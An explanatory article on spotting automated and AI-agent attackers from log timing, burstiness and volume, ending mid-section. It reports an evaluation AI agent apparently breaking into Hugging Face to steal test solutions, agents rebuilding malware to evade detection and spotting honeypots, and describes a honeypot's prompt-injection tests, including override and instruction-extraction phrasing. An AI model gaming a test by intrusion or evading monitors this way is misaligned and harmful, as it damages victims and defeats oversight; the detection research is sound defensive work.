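# Detecting automated attackers from traffic timing and volume

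## What defenders record and whom they try to tell apart

Intrusion detection means finding unauthorised activity on computers and networks from the records those systems keep. Much of it examines content, such as the text of a command or the bytes of a file. Detection from timing and volume uses only when each action happened, how many actions there were and how much data moved. This works because attackers do much of their work through software, which can act faster, longer and more regularly than a person can. The main difficulty is that legitimate users also do much of their work through software.

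The basic unit is the event, a single recorded action with a timestamp, such as a command, login, web request or connection. A gap is the time between two consecutive events from the same actor. A session is a run of events that a defender attributes to one actor on one system.

### What the logs contain

Network connection records are the most general kind of log. Zeek, a widely used open-source network monitor, keeps them in *conn.log*. The manual page for that log gives an example from 5 June 2020, when a machine on a local network contacted a web server at 14:39:59 UTC. The connection lasted 0.254 seconds, the machine sent 77 bytes of application data and received 295, and both sides closed the connection normally. The record shows which machines communicated, when, for how long, by which protocol and how much data they sent, but not the content of that data.

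Zeek writes its timestamps to the microsecond, so defenders can measure very short gaps. Another entry shows the same machine querying a name server, which translates web names into addresses, 0.124 seconds before it contacted the web server. Both entries probably come from a single command, because the web request came from curl, a command-line download tool that looks up a name before it connects. The gap therefore reflects how the software works, and would be much the same whether a person or a program issued the command.

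Other logs reflect the attacker's decisions more directly. A web server writes a line for each request, with the source address, the page, a result code and the size of the reply. Login logs hold the account, the origin of the attempt and whether it succeeded. Shell logs hold the commands run on a machine. Cloud audit logs list calls to a cloud provider's management interface, such as creating a server or reading a stored password, together with the identity that made each call. These logs vary in how precisely they record time. Common web-server formats give times only to the second, so ten requests in the same second look simultaneous, and a Linux shell's history file often holds no times unless an administrator has turned them on.

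Encryption now covers most web traffic, so a defender watching the network usually cannot read the contents of packets, but can still see their timing, size and destination. The internet's standards body, the IETF, acknowledges in *RFC 9846* (2026) that an observer can learn usable information from the length and timing of encrypted packets. The document specifies TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts web connections. TLS 1.3 lets an application pad its messages with filler, or send filler alone to hide its silences, but requires neither. The IETF expects strong protection of this sort to add delay and extra traffic. The specification treats the leak as a weakness because eavesdroppers can exploit it against ordinary users, but defenders also use it to detect intruders. Encryption does not limit what the server itself can log, because the server decrypts each request before logging it.

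### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders usually need several steps to get what they want. They scan for systems they can reach, enter through a flaw or with a stolen password, explore what they have found, spread to other machines and finally copy data out. Security professionals mostly take their names for these stages from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* explains that exploration is called "discovery", spread is "lateral movement" and theft is "exfiltration". The categories change between releases. For example, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 19 split defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment.

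Events do not fall evenly across the stages. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, and the intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters of servers over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts from the company's later technical report:

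- 9 July: 3,779 actions, on escaping a sandbox and setting up remote control
- 10 July: 1,135, on reconnaissance
- 11 July: 7,677, on moving through the server clusters and the network
- 12 July: 3,892, on the internal network and source code
- 13 July: 1,130, on exfiltration, keeping access and cleaning up

The busiest day had nearly seven times as many actions as 13 July, the day of exfiltration, although that day's record stops in the early afternoon. A defender who watched only the number of actions would have seen the peak two days before exfiltration. Defenders rarely have such a full record. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face explains that it rebuilt the actions from the intruder's own logs on a code sandbox. A victim's ordinary monitoring may catch only some of these actions.

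### Who is at work

A session can come from a script, an AI agent, a human operator or a mixture of these. A script is conventional attack software that follows fixed instructions without a language model, such as a program that tries ten thousand passwords from a list. An AI agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through a tool and reads the result. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, runs the commands and enforces time limits. A human operator chooses and issues the commands directly. In a mixture, a person directs scripts or agents and steps in at intervals.

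The Hugging Face intruder was an AI agent that nobody had directed at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running it on its own infrastructure as part of an evaluation, and Hugging Face infers that the agent broke in to steal the test's solutions rather than solve the challenge. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as apparently one of the first documented attacks driven by an AI agent. Criminals are working towards the same autonomy. Poireault's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (October 2026) reported on an agent designed to run a full attack without human intervention.

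Most attacks still mix human and automated work. Someone has to decide which organisation is worth attacking and how to use the stolen data, but the work in between is repetitive and easy to automate. Such mixtures were common before language models too, since hardly anyone scans a network by hand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI executed or orchestrated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed the results. One espionage group, which Anthropic's evidence links to the Russian actor Midnight Blizzard, automated most of its work from phishing to theft, and its human member stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind the workflows. A Chinese-speaking group kept its vulnerability research running while its members were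 away, but they took part themselves once a break-in had succeeded. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only attackers who use its own models, so the cases are weak evidence of exact proportions.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack with the same division of labour, seen from the victim's side. A person set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, while AI agents mapped the network, searched code repositories for passwords and took over the system that stored administrative secrets. The whole intrusion took less than 10 hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would take around two weeks to do the equivalent work.

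Logs are harder to interpret when an intrusion mixes people, scripts and AI models, because the traffic shows the pace of whatever issued the last command. Anthropic found operators who gave an AI a general goal and let it write and run scripts until it had finished. An intrusion of that kind has the pace of a script within each burst, the pace of a model between bursts, and perhaps the working hours of a person across the week. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a campaign that the company made public in November 2025, in which the AI worked at "physically impossible request rates" against targets that people had selected. That rate rules out a person typing the commands, but a person could still have been in charge.

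### Automated, AI or malicious

When a log shows unusual activity, it is easy to confuse the questions of whether it is automated, whether an AI agent is behind it, and whether it is malicious. Timing helps defenders a lot with the first question, only a little with the second, and hardly at all with the third.

A nightly backup program might log in to a file server at two every morning, open 40,000 files within minutes and send 200 gigabytes to an outside address. The gaps between its actions are too short for a person, its start time barely varies, and it sends far more data than any employee does during the day. These signs show that it is automated, and a mass of reads followed by a large outbound transfer at night also resembles theft. The backup is harmless because the company scheduled it, gave it the credential it uses and owns the storage that receives the data, but timestamps don't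 show any of this. An attack can also involve no automation, as when an intruder with a stolen password logs in during office hours and reads a few documents at human speed.

It is harder to tell whether an AI agent is behind automated activity. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines marketplaces where software can post paid tasks for people. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. The study treats an account as probably non-human if it shows at least two of these traits: such bursts, reused templates, and return addresses for automatic replies. It warns that a post through a programming interface does not strictly imply autonomous AI, since people can use the same interface directly. The evidence supports automation, but an ordinary script could have produced all of it.

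All three experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped control, doubted that timing could serve as the main way to tell AI from people. They argued that attackers can disguise timing, and that an agent with no deadline might split a large task into ordinary steps, which could make its timing look human even if it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. This is informed opinion from three people rather than measurement. Unit 42's investigators recognised AI largely by what it left behind, such as structured text files that agents used to pass information to one another.

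ATT&CK, the standard vocabulary for attacker behavior, does not help much either. Anthropic mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK categories. Every observation fit a category, but ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI that directs an attack without human intervention. ATT&CK classifies what an attacker does, and an AI agent does much the same things as earlier attackers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes this point about the Hugging Face case, describing the operator's speed and autonomy as new but its actions as familiar.

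Defenders responding to an alert must judge if the activity is malicious to decide whether to act, while automation mostly affects how quickly they act. Many companies now run their own AI agents for ordinary work, so even confidently identifying an AI agent doesn't establish whether its activity is malicious.

### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a program that reads logs and gives each case, such as a session or an hour of one machine's traffic, a score that rises with suspicion. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alert for an analyst to examine. Suppose that a company's systems handle 10,000 sessions, of which 100 belong to intruders, and that a detector produces these counts:

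| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 sessions, 100 of them malicious, and raises alerts on 90 malicious sessions and 99 harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of malicious sessions that raise an alert, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions that raise one, is 1%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 90 of 189, or about 48%. More than half of the alerts are false despite the low false-alarm rate because harmless sessions are so much more common. A lower alert threshold would catch some of the ten missed intrusions but add false alarms.

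Analysts learn the precision as they work through the 189 alerts. Nobody opens the 9,811 sessions that raised no alert, so the ten missed intrusions stay unknown, and a reliable detection rate has to come from a test in which someone already knows which sessions are attacks. A false-alarm rate measured on one network often doesn't hold on another. NIST (2003), the US standards agency, defines the measurement for a given environment and a particular time frame. A detector that raises few false alarms on a small office network may raise a great many at a company that runs a lot of scheduled jobs.

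The counts also depend on what the detector is meant to find. An alert on the nightly backup is a success for a detector of automation but a false alarm for a detector of intruders. A published detection rate means little unless the reader knows which of the two it measures.

Detectors score activity in two main ways. Signature detection compares it with descriptions of known attacks. *Network Intrusion Detection*, a survey by Feng and Sakurai (2025), reports that this method is highly accurate and raises few false alarms on threats that defenders have seen before. However, it cannot recognise a new attack, and an attacker can defeat it by encrypting or re-encoding the malicious content. It also checks patterns in isolation, so it can miss an intrusion whose stages each look innocent. Anomaly detection scores how far new activity departs from a baseline, which is a description of normal activity.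 Both the distinction and the official guidance long predate AI agents. Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) is still NIST's final version, because the agency retired a 2012 draft revision without completing it.

Defenders use timing and volume mainly for anomaly detection. A gap of 0.2 seconds or a count of 5,000 requests is informative only when it is unusual for that account or machine at that hour. AI has given defenders another reason to monitor such behaviour. The espionage group that Anthropic ties to Midnight Blizzard had agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until they no longer did. A rebuilt file escapes the old signature, but the intruder still has to explore, spread and copy data, all of which produces events.

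Hugging Face's anomaly detection system detected the intrusion at the company by correlating several signals. It used a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in the company's security data. Hugging Face does not single out timing or volume as the signal that revealed the intruder.

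## The pause between one action and the next

Part of the gap between two logged actions is time taken by the network and the machine under attack, which doesn't depend on who is attacking. The rest depends on how the attacker arrives at the next action. A script follows an instruction it already has, an AI agent waits for a model to write one, and a person has to read, decide and type. Defenders try to infer the kind of attacker from the length of the gap.

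### What fills a gap

A script usually needs less than a millisecond of computing per step, so the gaps between its actions are almost entirely time spent waiting for the network and the target's reply. If it sends each command only after the last one has finished, a distant server may record gaps of several hundred milliseconds. A script that keeps many connections open, or that doesn't wait for replies, can go much faster. Attackers had this speed long before language models. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of SQL Slammer, a worm that in 2003 doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds.

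An AI agent does the same waiting and then waits for a model as well. The harness has to send the output of the last command to the model, often across the internet to the model provider's servers, and cannot run the next command until the model has written it. The gap between two commands is then roughly:

gap = network delay + tool run time + time to process the output + (tokens written ÷ tokens per second)

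Language models write in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 0.6 seconds for a 60-token command. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs another 10 seconds. The same model can therefore be quick or slow depending on how much its operator lets it reason.

Between commands, a person reads the last result, thinks and types. At 40 words a minute, counting five characters to a word, typing a 30-character command alone takes nine seconds. Some human pauses can be much shorter, because pressing the up arrow and then Enter repeats the previous command in well under a second, and many common shell commands are only two or three letters long.

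An agent that chooses each command separately is usually slower than a script and faster than a person, though its speed overlaps considerably with both. Faster-than-human speed therefore identifies a machine, but not specifically an AI. The further a session's speed exceeds a person's, the less likely it is that a model chose each step.

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured how agents divide their time by running four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. Each run lasted up to 25 turns, normally with one command per turn. The median share of a run spent on model inference (waiting for the model) was 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 11.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 18.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31.1% for a small Qwen model running locally. Running tools took up most of the rest. The largest single cause of tool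 time was attempts to copy out a whole database, which the harness cut off after 300 seconds.

These shares describe whole runs, and a few five-minute waits can dominate a run even if most of its gaps are short. Many gaps in the same experiment do seem to have been short. The first successful break-in came after four to six turns, or about 15 to 30 seconds, which is roughly four to five seconds a turn. Erdem cautions that these times mostly reflect the connection to the model provider and how the harness works, so they would differ in another set-up.

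The target's log would not have shown the turns directly either, because the tools ran on the attacker's side and sent many requests for each command. Suppose an agent launches ten scans, each of 500 requests sent 20 milliseconds apart, and the model takes four seconds between scans. The web server records 5,000 requests and 4,999 gaps, but only nine of those gaps include the model's pause. The median gap is 20 milliseconds, the same as a script would produce. If the agent instead works in a shell on the target, each event is a command and the model's pauses are much easier to see.

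Harnesses also affect gaps independently of the model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) shows that a target can detect a harness's time limit by holding a request open until the attacker drops it. The target can also observe whether the harness runs tool calls one at a time or several at once, and both signs help identify the software. In ordinary timing analysis, a run of long gaps of the same length may therefore come from a time limit rather than from a person stopping to think.

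### Palisade's SSH honeypot

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, has tried to tell scripts, agents and people apart using a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts and records attackers. Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe the design in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. They modified Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that imitates a machine reachable over SSH, the standard protocol for remote command-line access. They made it advertise a vulnerable version of SSH and changed its default users and outputs to make it more convincing. They placed it on 10 internet addresses in various countries, gave it domain names that looked sensitive, and listed it on Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines.

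The first test in the honeypot is a prompt injection, text meant to give a language model new instructions. Reworr and Volkov put such text in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. An ordinary script isn't built to interpret the text, so it carries on, but a language model may follow the instructions. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* gives "What sound do cats make?" as an example of a question that a conventional bot can't answer.

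In laboratory trials on two types of agent built on GPT-4o, the success of an injection depended heavily on its wording. Telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions worked 82% of the time on one type and 6% on the other. An injection presented as an important message diverted both types every time. Getting an agent to reveal its original instructions was harder and succeeded in 40% of trials. The honeypot therefore tries to divert the attacker first, and asks for the instructions only if that works.

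A person can also read the injected text and answer it, so Reworr and Volkov added a timing test. They recorded 173 gaps from their laboratory agents, 76 of them in response to injections. The mean was 1.20 seconds and the median 1.06. The agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, so the researchers set the cut-off there. For people, they report only that testers needed several seconds to read, understand and type, and give no distribution. The cut-off is based on one model in one set of harnesses, with only a loose estimate of human speed.

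The paper also contains a histogram of 13,638 gaps from the public deployment, with a mean of 0.67 seconds and a median of 0.69. It is easy to take these for the speed of AI attackers, but they cover all bots. The honeypot found only eight possible AI agents among 8,130,731 interactions, so nearly all of the gaps must come from ordinary scripts. Most of these gaps are also under 1.7 seconds, so the timing test alone would pass almost every script on the internet. The injected prompt separates AI from scripts, the timing separates machines from people, and a session has to pass both tests before Palisade counts it as a confirmed agent. Together the tests allow these readings:

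| | Follows the injected prompt | Ignores the injected prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Short gaps | AI agent | Script, a person pasting commands, or an agent that resists injection |
| Long gaps | Slow agent, or a person who read the text | Person, slow script, or a slow agent that resists injection |

Two sessions in the paper show how much judgement this involves. One had 37 gaps, with a mean of 1.63 seconds and a median of 1.72, and responded to an injection once. The researchers counted it as passing both tests, although its median was almost exactly at the cut-off. The other had 266 gaps, with a mean of 5.91 seconds and a median of 4.27, and many of its gaps exceeded 10 seconds. It also responded to the injections, but the researchers thought it was probably a person, though possibly a slow agent.

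The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows the latest counts of 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents that passed the injection test and 3 confirmed agents that passed both tests. Its monthly chart ends in December 2025. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, so there may be fewer separate attackers. "Confirmed" means only that the attacker passed both tests, because a honeypot gives no direct view of what is running at the other end of the connection.

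AI attackers may be more common than the one in a million counted here. The period covered ends before the agent-driven intrusions of 2026. The injection test has also become weaker, because developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions, as Pasquini and colleagues note in a paper co-written with Reworr. The test can't distinguish an agent that ignores the injected instructions from a script. The same paper cites an attack agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, compared with 19% without them. An agent that recognises a honeypot may leave before it can be tested. Three is therefore best treated as the minimum number of AI agents that reached the honeypot, and even that assumes the timing test correctly ruled out people.

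### Whether a cut-off below two seconds still works

Newer measurements suggest that many agents now take longer than the 1.7-second cut-off. In Erdem's experiment, successful replies from Claude Sonnet 4 took between 2.2 and 5.0 seconds, before any tool had run. A defender using the honeypot's timing test would normally classify an agent with those delays as human. The runs date from March 2026 and used a 2025 model, so they don't show how fast the newest models are. But a model that reasons at length before each command will be slower than the GPT-4o agents that Palisade used to set the cut-off, so the test is more likely to mistake it for a person. A small model on fast hardware could still be well under the cut-off.

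Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, reported in 2026 that agents using a browser often went 2 to 3 seconds without any mouse activity, which it attributed to the agent's "thinking". These gaps can't be compared directly with gaps between shell commands, because a browser agent may also have to wait for a page to load and then interpret a screenshot of it. But they do show an agent working at a pace that a person could easily match.

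Akamai trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to detect agents mainly from sequences of mouse events rather than from these pauses. Agents tended to move straight to a target and click, while people wandered and backtracked. The company suggests adding the mean and standard deviation of the pauses as a future improvement, so its work does not test how well timing performs. Most of the detector's false alarms were people who opened a page, clicked one link and left, moving as directly as an agent would.

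Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested more directly how useful gaps between actions are for detection. They expected agents to alternate between bursts of actions less than a second apart and pauses of more than a second while the model worked. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser and compared them with human sessions and simulated bots. Detectors with only the categories "human" and "bot" performed poorly on agents, and one classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. A detector with a third category for agents identified every agent session.

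However, the researchers could still detect every agent after removing every feature that described the pauses. Two other features were enough: how often the browser reported mouse movement and how much the length of each click varied. Both reflect the software that controls the browser rather than the model's thinking time. The result is limited because the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, while the agents did ordinary web tasks. Detection held up, though, when the researchers left out the features most affected by this difference. Pauses may still carry information, but the browser supplied better evidence. A defender watching an SSH session has no mouse movements to examine and may have to rely on the pauses.

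Two other honeypots recorded even slower traffic. daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers, summarises a researcher's account of a suspected AI agent that sent 58 requests to a decoy website over 19 minutes. They arrived in bursts but averaged one every 20 seconds. The researcher suspected an agent because it switched between tools, changed strategy midway and picked out fake passwords hidden in the page. *OllamaDrama* (2026), which imitated exposed servers for running language models, found a median gap of a few minutes for addresses that kept returning. Much of that traffic looked like automated probing, so a long gap is not good evidence of a person.

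| Actor | What the gap separates | Length | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| All bots, mostly scripts | Shell commands | 0.69 s (median) | Reworr and Volkov |
| GPT-4o agents in a laboratory | Shell commands | 1.06 s (median) | Reworr and Volkov |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Request to the model and its reply | 2.2–5.0 s | Erdem |
| AI agents in a browser | Mouse activity | Often 2–3 s | Akamai |
| Probable person | Shell commands | 4.27 s (median) | Reworr and Volkov |
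| Suspected AI agent | Web requests | About 20 s (mean) | daily.dev |
| Returning addresses | Requests to a decoy model server | A few minutes (median) | *OllamaDrama* |

Raising the cut-off to five seconds would include most of the slower agents, but also the session that Reworr and Volkov attributed to a person. A low cut-off is still useful, because a steady run of different, fairly long commands less than a second apart is strong evidence of automation. Gaps of several seconds, however, could come from an agent, a person or a script. None of these studies timed current agents, people and scripts at the same shell prompt, and defenders would need those timings to choose a better cut-off.

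An attacker's decisions can sometimes distinguish an agent from a person when timing can't. In *What the Largest Controlled Study of AI Attackers Reveals About Cyber Deception* (2026), the security company Horizon3 compared 21 AI models with 47 human red-teamers, professionals who attack systems to test them. The models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time and the people 37%. People made this mistake often enough that falling for one decoy would not show whether an attacker was an agent or a person.

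### How much one gap is worth

A cut-off discards most of the information in a gap. It treats 1.8 seconds the same as 30 seconds, although 30 seconds is much more typical of a person. A likelihood ratio keeps that information. It is the probability of the evidence if an AI agent is acting, divided by its probability if a person is typing.

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any measurement. Suppose that gaps from both actors follow a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the gaps form a bell curve. This is a reasonable shape for gaps because they can't be negative and a few of them are very long. Let the median be 2.5 seconds for the agent and 15 seconds for the person, and let the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.8 for both. The likelihood ratio for a gap of *x* seconds is then:

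LR(*x*) = exp{ [(ln *x* − ln 15)² − (ln *x* − ln 2.5)²] ÷ (2 × 0.8²) }

For a gap of 3 seconds, the two squared terms are 2.59 and 0.03. Their difference divided by 1.28 is about 2.0, and exp(2.0) is about 7.4, so the gap is about 7.4 times as probable from an agent as from a person. A gap of 6.1 seconds favours neither, and longer gaps favour a person. At 4.27 seconds, the median gap in the session that Reworr and Volkov thought was human, the ratio favours an agent by about 2.75 to 1.

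That last figure depends on the assumptions as much as on the session. If people working in a shell typically paused for 6 seconds instead of 15, the 3-second gap would favour the agent by only 1.4 to 1. The ratio is also not the probability that an agent is at work, which depends on how common agents are. If people were 20 times as common as agents in sessions of this kind, a person would still be more likely than an agent after a single 3-second gap.

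The ratio also compares only the explanations included in it. Under these assumptions, a gap of 0.05 seconds favours the agent over the person by about 700,000 to 1, but the agent would produce a gap that short only about once in two million times. The obvious explanation is a script. A defender who left scripts out of the comparison would confidently report an AI agent and almost certainly be wrong.

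Multiplying the ratios for several gaps is valid only if the gaps are independent once the actor is known, meaning that the length of one gap does not help predict the next. Gaps within a session are rarely independent. A person who types quickly, knows the system and is using short commands will produce many short gaps in a row. Multiplying the ratios for ten gaps of 3 seconds would favour the agent by more than 400 million to 1, but all ten gaps may be short because the same person is fast, in which case multiplying counts that fact ten times.

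A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose that the logarithms of any two gaps in a session have a correlation of *ρ*, the same for agents and people. The correct logarithm of the combined ratio is then the sum of the logarithms of the separate ratios divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the number of gaps. With ten gaps and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the ten gaps provide only as much evidence as about 1.8 independent ones. The combined ratio falls from more than 400 million to about 38 to 1, which is still useful evidence but far from certainty.

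The correlation will vary with the task and the actor, and a defender may not know it. A safer approach is to collect whole sessions from known agents and known people, and compare how often each group produces a session with a median gap as short as the one under investigation. Each session then counts once, however many commands it contains. This requires many labelled sessions, which are hard to get. The Palisade honeypot recorded only three confirmed agents in more than 16 million interactions.

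### Pasted commands and people running tools

Even a well-calibrated likelihood ratio can fail if the gap between commands does not measure the actor's thinking time. An intruder who keeps useful commands in a text file can paste ten of them into a shell at once. The server records them a few milliseconds apart because the gaps depend on how fast the shell works through the pasted text. Both the cut-off and the likelihood ratio then rule out a person, although a person chose every command and was at the keyboard.

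The injected prompt helps here if the defender times the delay between displaying its question and receiving a correct answer. Nobody can prepare the answer before seeing the question, so that delay has to include some reading and thinking. A very short delay is hard for a person to achieve, even with a file of prepared commands. The median gap over a whole session is weaker evidence, because most of the commands may not depend on anything the target has just displayed. In the fast session that Reworr and Volkov describe, the median covered 37 gaps, only one of which was a response to an injection.

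Pasting alone does not reliably distinguish a person from an agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents, each run through 1,000 trials, with 56 students doing the same three tasks on an instrumented website. Some agents pasted text into forms and others entered it one keystroke at a time, but typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour together separated the agents from the students and from one another. Mistakes can be more revealing than speed. A security researcher who posts as hrbrmstrMD (2026) has watched frustrated attackers type commands by hand, with typos, while trying to work out why a decoy router wasn't behaving properly.

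Timing is also hard to interpret when people run tools. An intruder types one command to start a network scanner, the target receives thousands of connections within seconds, and then nothing may arrive for a few minutes while the intruder reads the results. An agent that starts the same scanner and then waits a few minutes for another tool to finish could leave a very similar record, as could a script with a built-in delay. The scanner produces the burst in all three cases, and the pause afterwards has several plausible causes.

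People also work with chatbots, copying the target's output into a chat window and pasting the suggested command back. The chatbot may obey a prompt injected in that output, so the session can pass Palisade's test for AI even though the copying makes it too slow to pass the timing test for a machine. The slow session with 266 gaps could have come from a person using a chatbot, from a slow agent, or from a person who read the injected prompt and chose to follow it.

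## Burstiness and daily rhythm

Two sessions can have the same average gap between commands and still look quite different. A script may send one command every 10 seconds, while a person may average the same rate by typing several commands in quick succession and then reading for a minute. Defenders can learn more from how the gaps vary, and from the hours when activity starts and stops, than from the average gap.

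### Random timing as a reference

To decide whether events are unusually regular or unusually clustered, statisticians compare them with events that happen at random. The usual reference is the Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant average rate and independently of one another. It is memoryless, meaning that the chance of an event in the next second is the same whether the last one came a moment ago or an hour ago. The gaps then follow an exponential distribution. If the mean gap is *m*, the probability that a gap lasts longer than *t* is:

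P(gap > *t*) = exp(−*t* ÷ *m*)

If the gaps between events follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds, about 37% of gaps are longer than 10 seconds, but only about one in 400 is longer than a minute. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. The standard deviation of the gaps is below their mean when events are regular and above it when events are clustered.

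### Bursts in human activity

Models of human activity long assumed Poisson timing. Barabási (2005) disputed this in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*. In the email records of several thousand users, a person would send several messages in quick succession and then none for a long time. The gaps between messages had a heavy tail, meaning very long ones were far more common than Poisson timing allows. For one user, the frequency of gaps of length *τ* fell roughly in proportion to 1/*τ*, a power law with an exponent of 1. Other researchers had found similar patterns in instant messages, print jobs, file transfers and online games.

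Barabási attributed the bursts to the way people choose what to do next. In his model, a person keeps a list of tasks, always does the most important one, and then adds a new task of random importance. Important tasks get done almost at once, and the rest wait while more important ones arrive. The waiting times follow a power law with an exponent of 1, even if the list holds only two tasks. If the person picks tasks at random instead, the waiting times are exponentially distributed.

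Others soon disputed both the power law and the explanation. In *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral (2005) reanalysed the same emails and found that a log-normal distribution fitted better. Even when they gave the power law a 90% prior probability, the log-normal's probability after seeing the data was indistinguishable from one. In *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, Barabási, Goh and Vazquez (2005) accepted that a log-normal might fit some users equally well, but argued that the records were too short to tell which distribution was right and that their critics had offered no mechanism for producing a log-normal.

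The reply also explained that about 5% of the emails were less than ten seconds apart because the mail system split messages with very long recipient lists into batches, which the log recorded as separate emails. Security logs can mislead in the same way when one command produces many entries.

In *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009) then proposed a mechanism based on sleep and work. In their model, a person starts bursts of email at random, but at a rate that rises and falls over the day and week. Each burst contains several more emails, also sent at random but at a faster rate. They tested the model on 394 accounts from a European university. A standard statistical test rejected it for only one account, and rejected a power law for 344. The power law predicted too few gaps of 16 to 32 hours, the time from one working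 day to the next. However, at the test's 5% significance level, even a correct model should fail for about 20 of 394 accounts by chance. The single failure may mean the model is flexible enough to fit almost any record of this length.

Daily cycles probably explain only part of the burstiness. *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (2011) adjusted phone records to remove regular cycles and found that most people's calls remained bursty. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) warn in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that common ways of fitting a power law to a distribution's tail, such as drawing a straight line through a logarithmic plot, can give inaccurate exponents and don't show whether the data follow a power law at all. They recommend testing the fit and comparing it with other distributions.

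The cause of the bursts affects what defenders should expect from AI agents. If long silences come from sleep and office hours, an agent that runs continuously should lack them, but if they come from ranking tasks by importance, an agent that ranks its own tasks might produce them too. The email research can't show which explanation applies to intrusions, because it mostly concerns gaps of minutes to days, while commands within a session are often seconds apart.

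### Measuring burstiness

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. The burstiness parameter *B* puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, credit it to Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*. If *m* is the mean gap and *s* is the standard deviation:

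*B* = (*s* − *m*) ÷ (*s* + *m*)

Perfectly regular events give −1, a Poisson process gives 0, and extremely clustered events approach 1. Doubling every gap leaves *B* unchanged, so it measures the pattern separately from the speed. The following sequences are illustrative:

| Sequence | Gaps in seconds | Mean | Standard deviation | *B* | Corrected *B* |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Script | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
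| Agent | 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 3, 5, 2, 4 | 3 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.55 |
| Person | 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 60, 28 | 10 | 18.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Agent with a slow tool | 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 3, 5, 2, 300 | 32.6 | 89.1 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

For the agent, *B* is (1 − 3) ÷ (1 + 3), or −0.5. The person types most commands quickly but stops twice to read, which raises *B* to 0.30. In the last sequence, the agent's first nine gaps are unchanged, but the final gap includes a 300-second tool run, such as a slow scan. This raises the agent's *B* to 0.46, so it looks burstier than the person.

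The last column corrects for short samples. Kim and Jo show that the number of gaps limits how high *B* can go. With ten gaps the maximum is 0.5, so the agent's 0.46 is already close to it. A random sequence of that length would also score about −0.05 instead of 0. With *n* gaps and a coefficient of variation *r*, their corrected measure is:

*A* = [√(*n* + 1) × *r* − √(*n* − 1)] ÷ [(√(*n* + 1) − 2) × *r* + √(*n* − 1)]

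The correction makes it fairer to compare a short session with a long one, but ten gaps still provide less information than a thousand. It also doesn't address the slow tool.

### Slow tools and irregular agents

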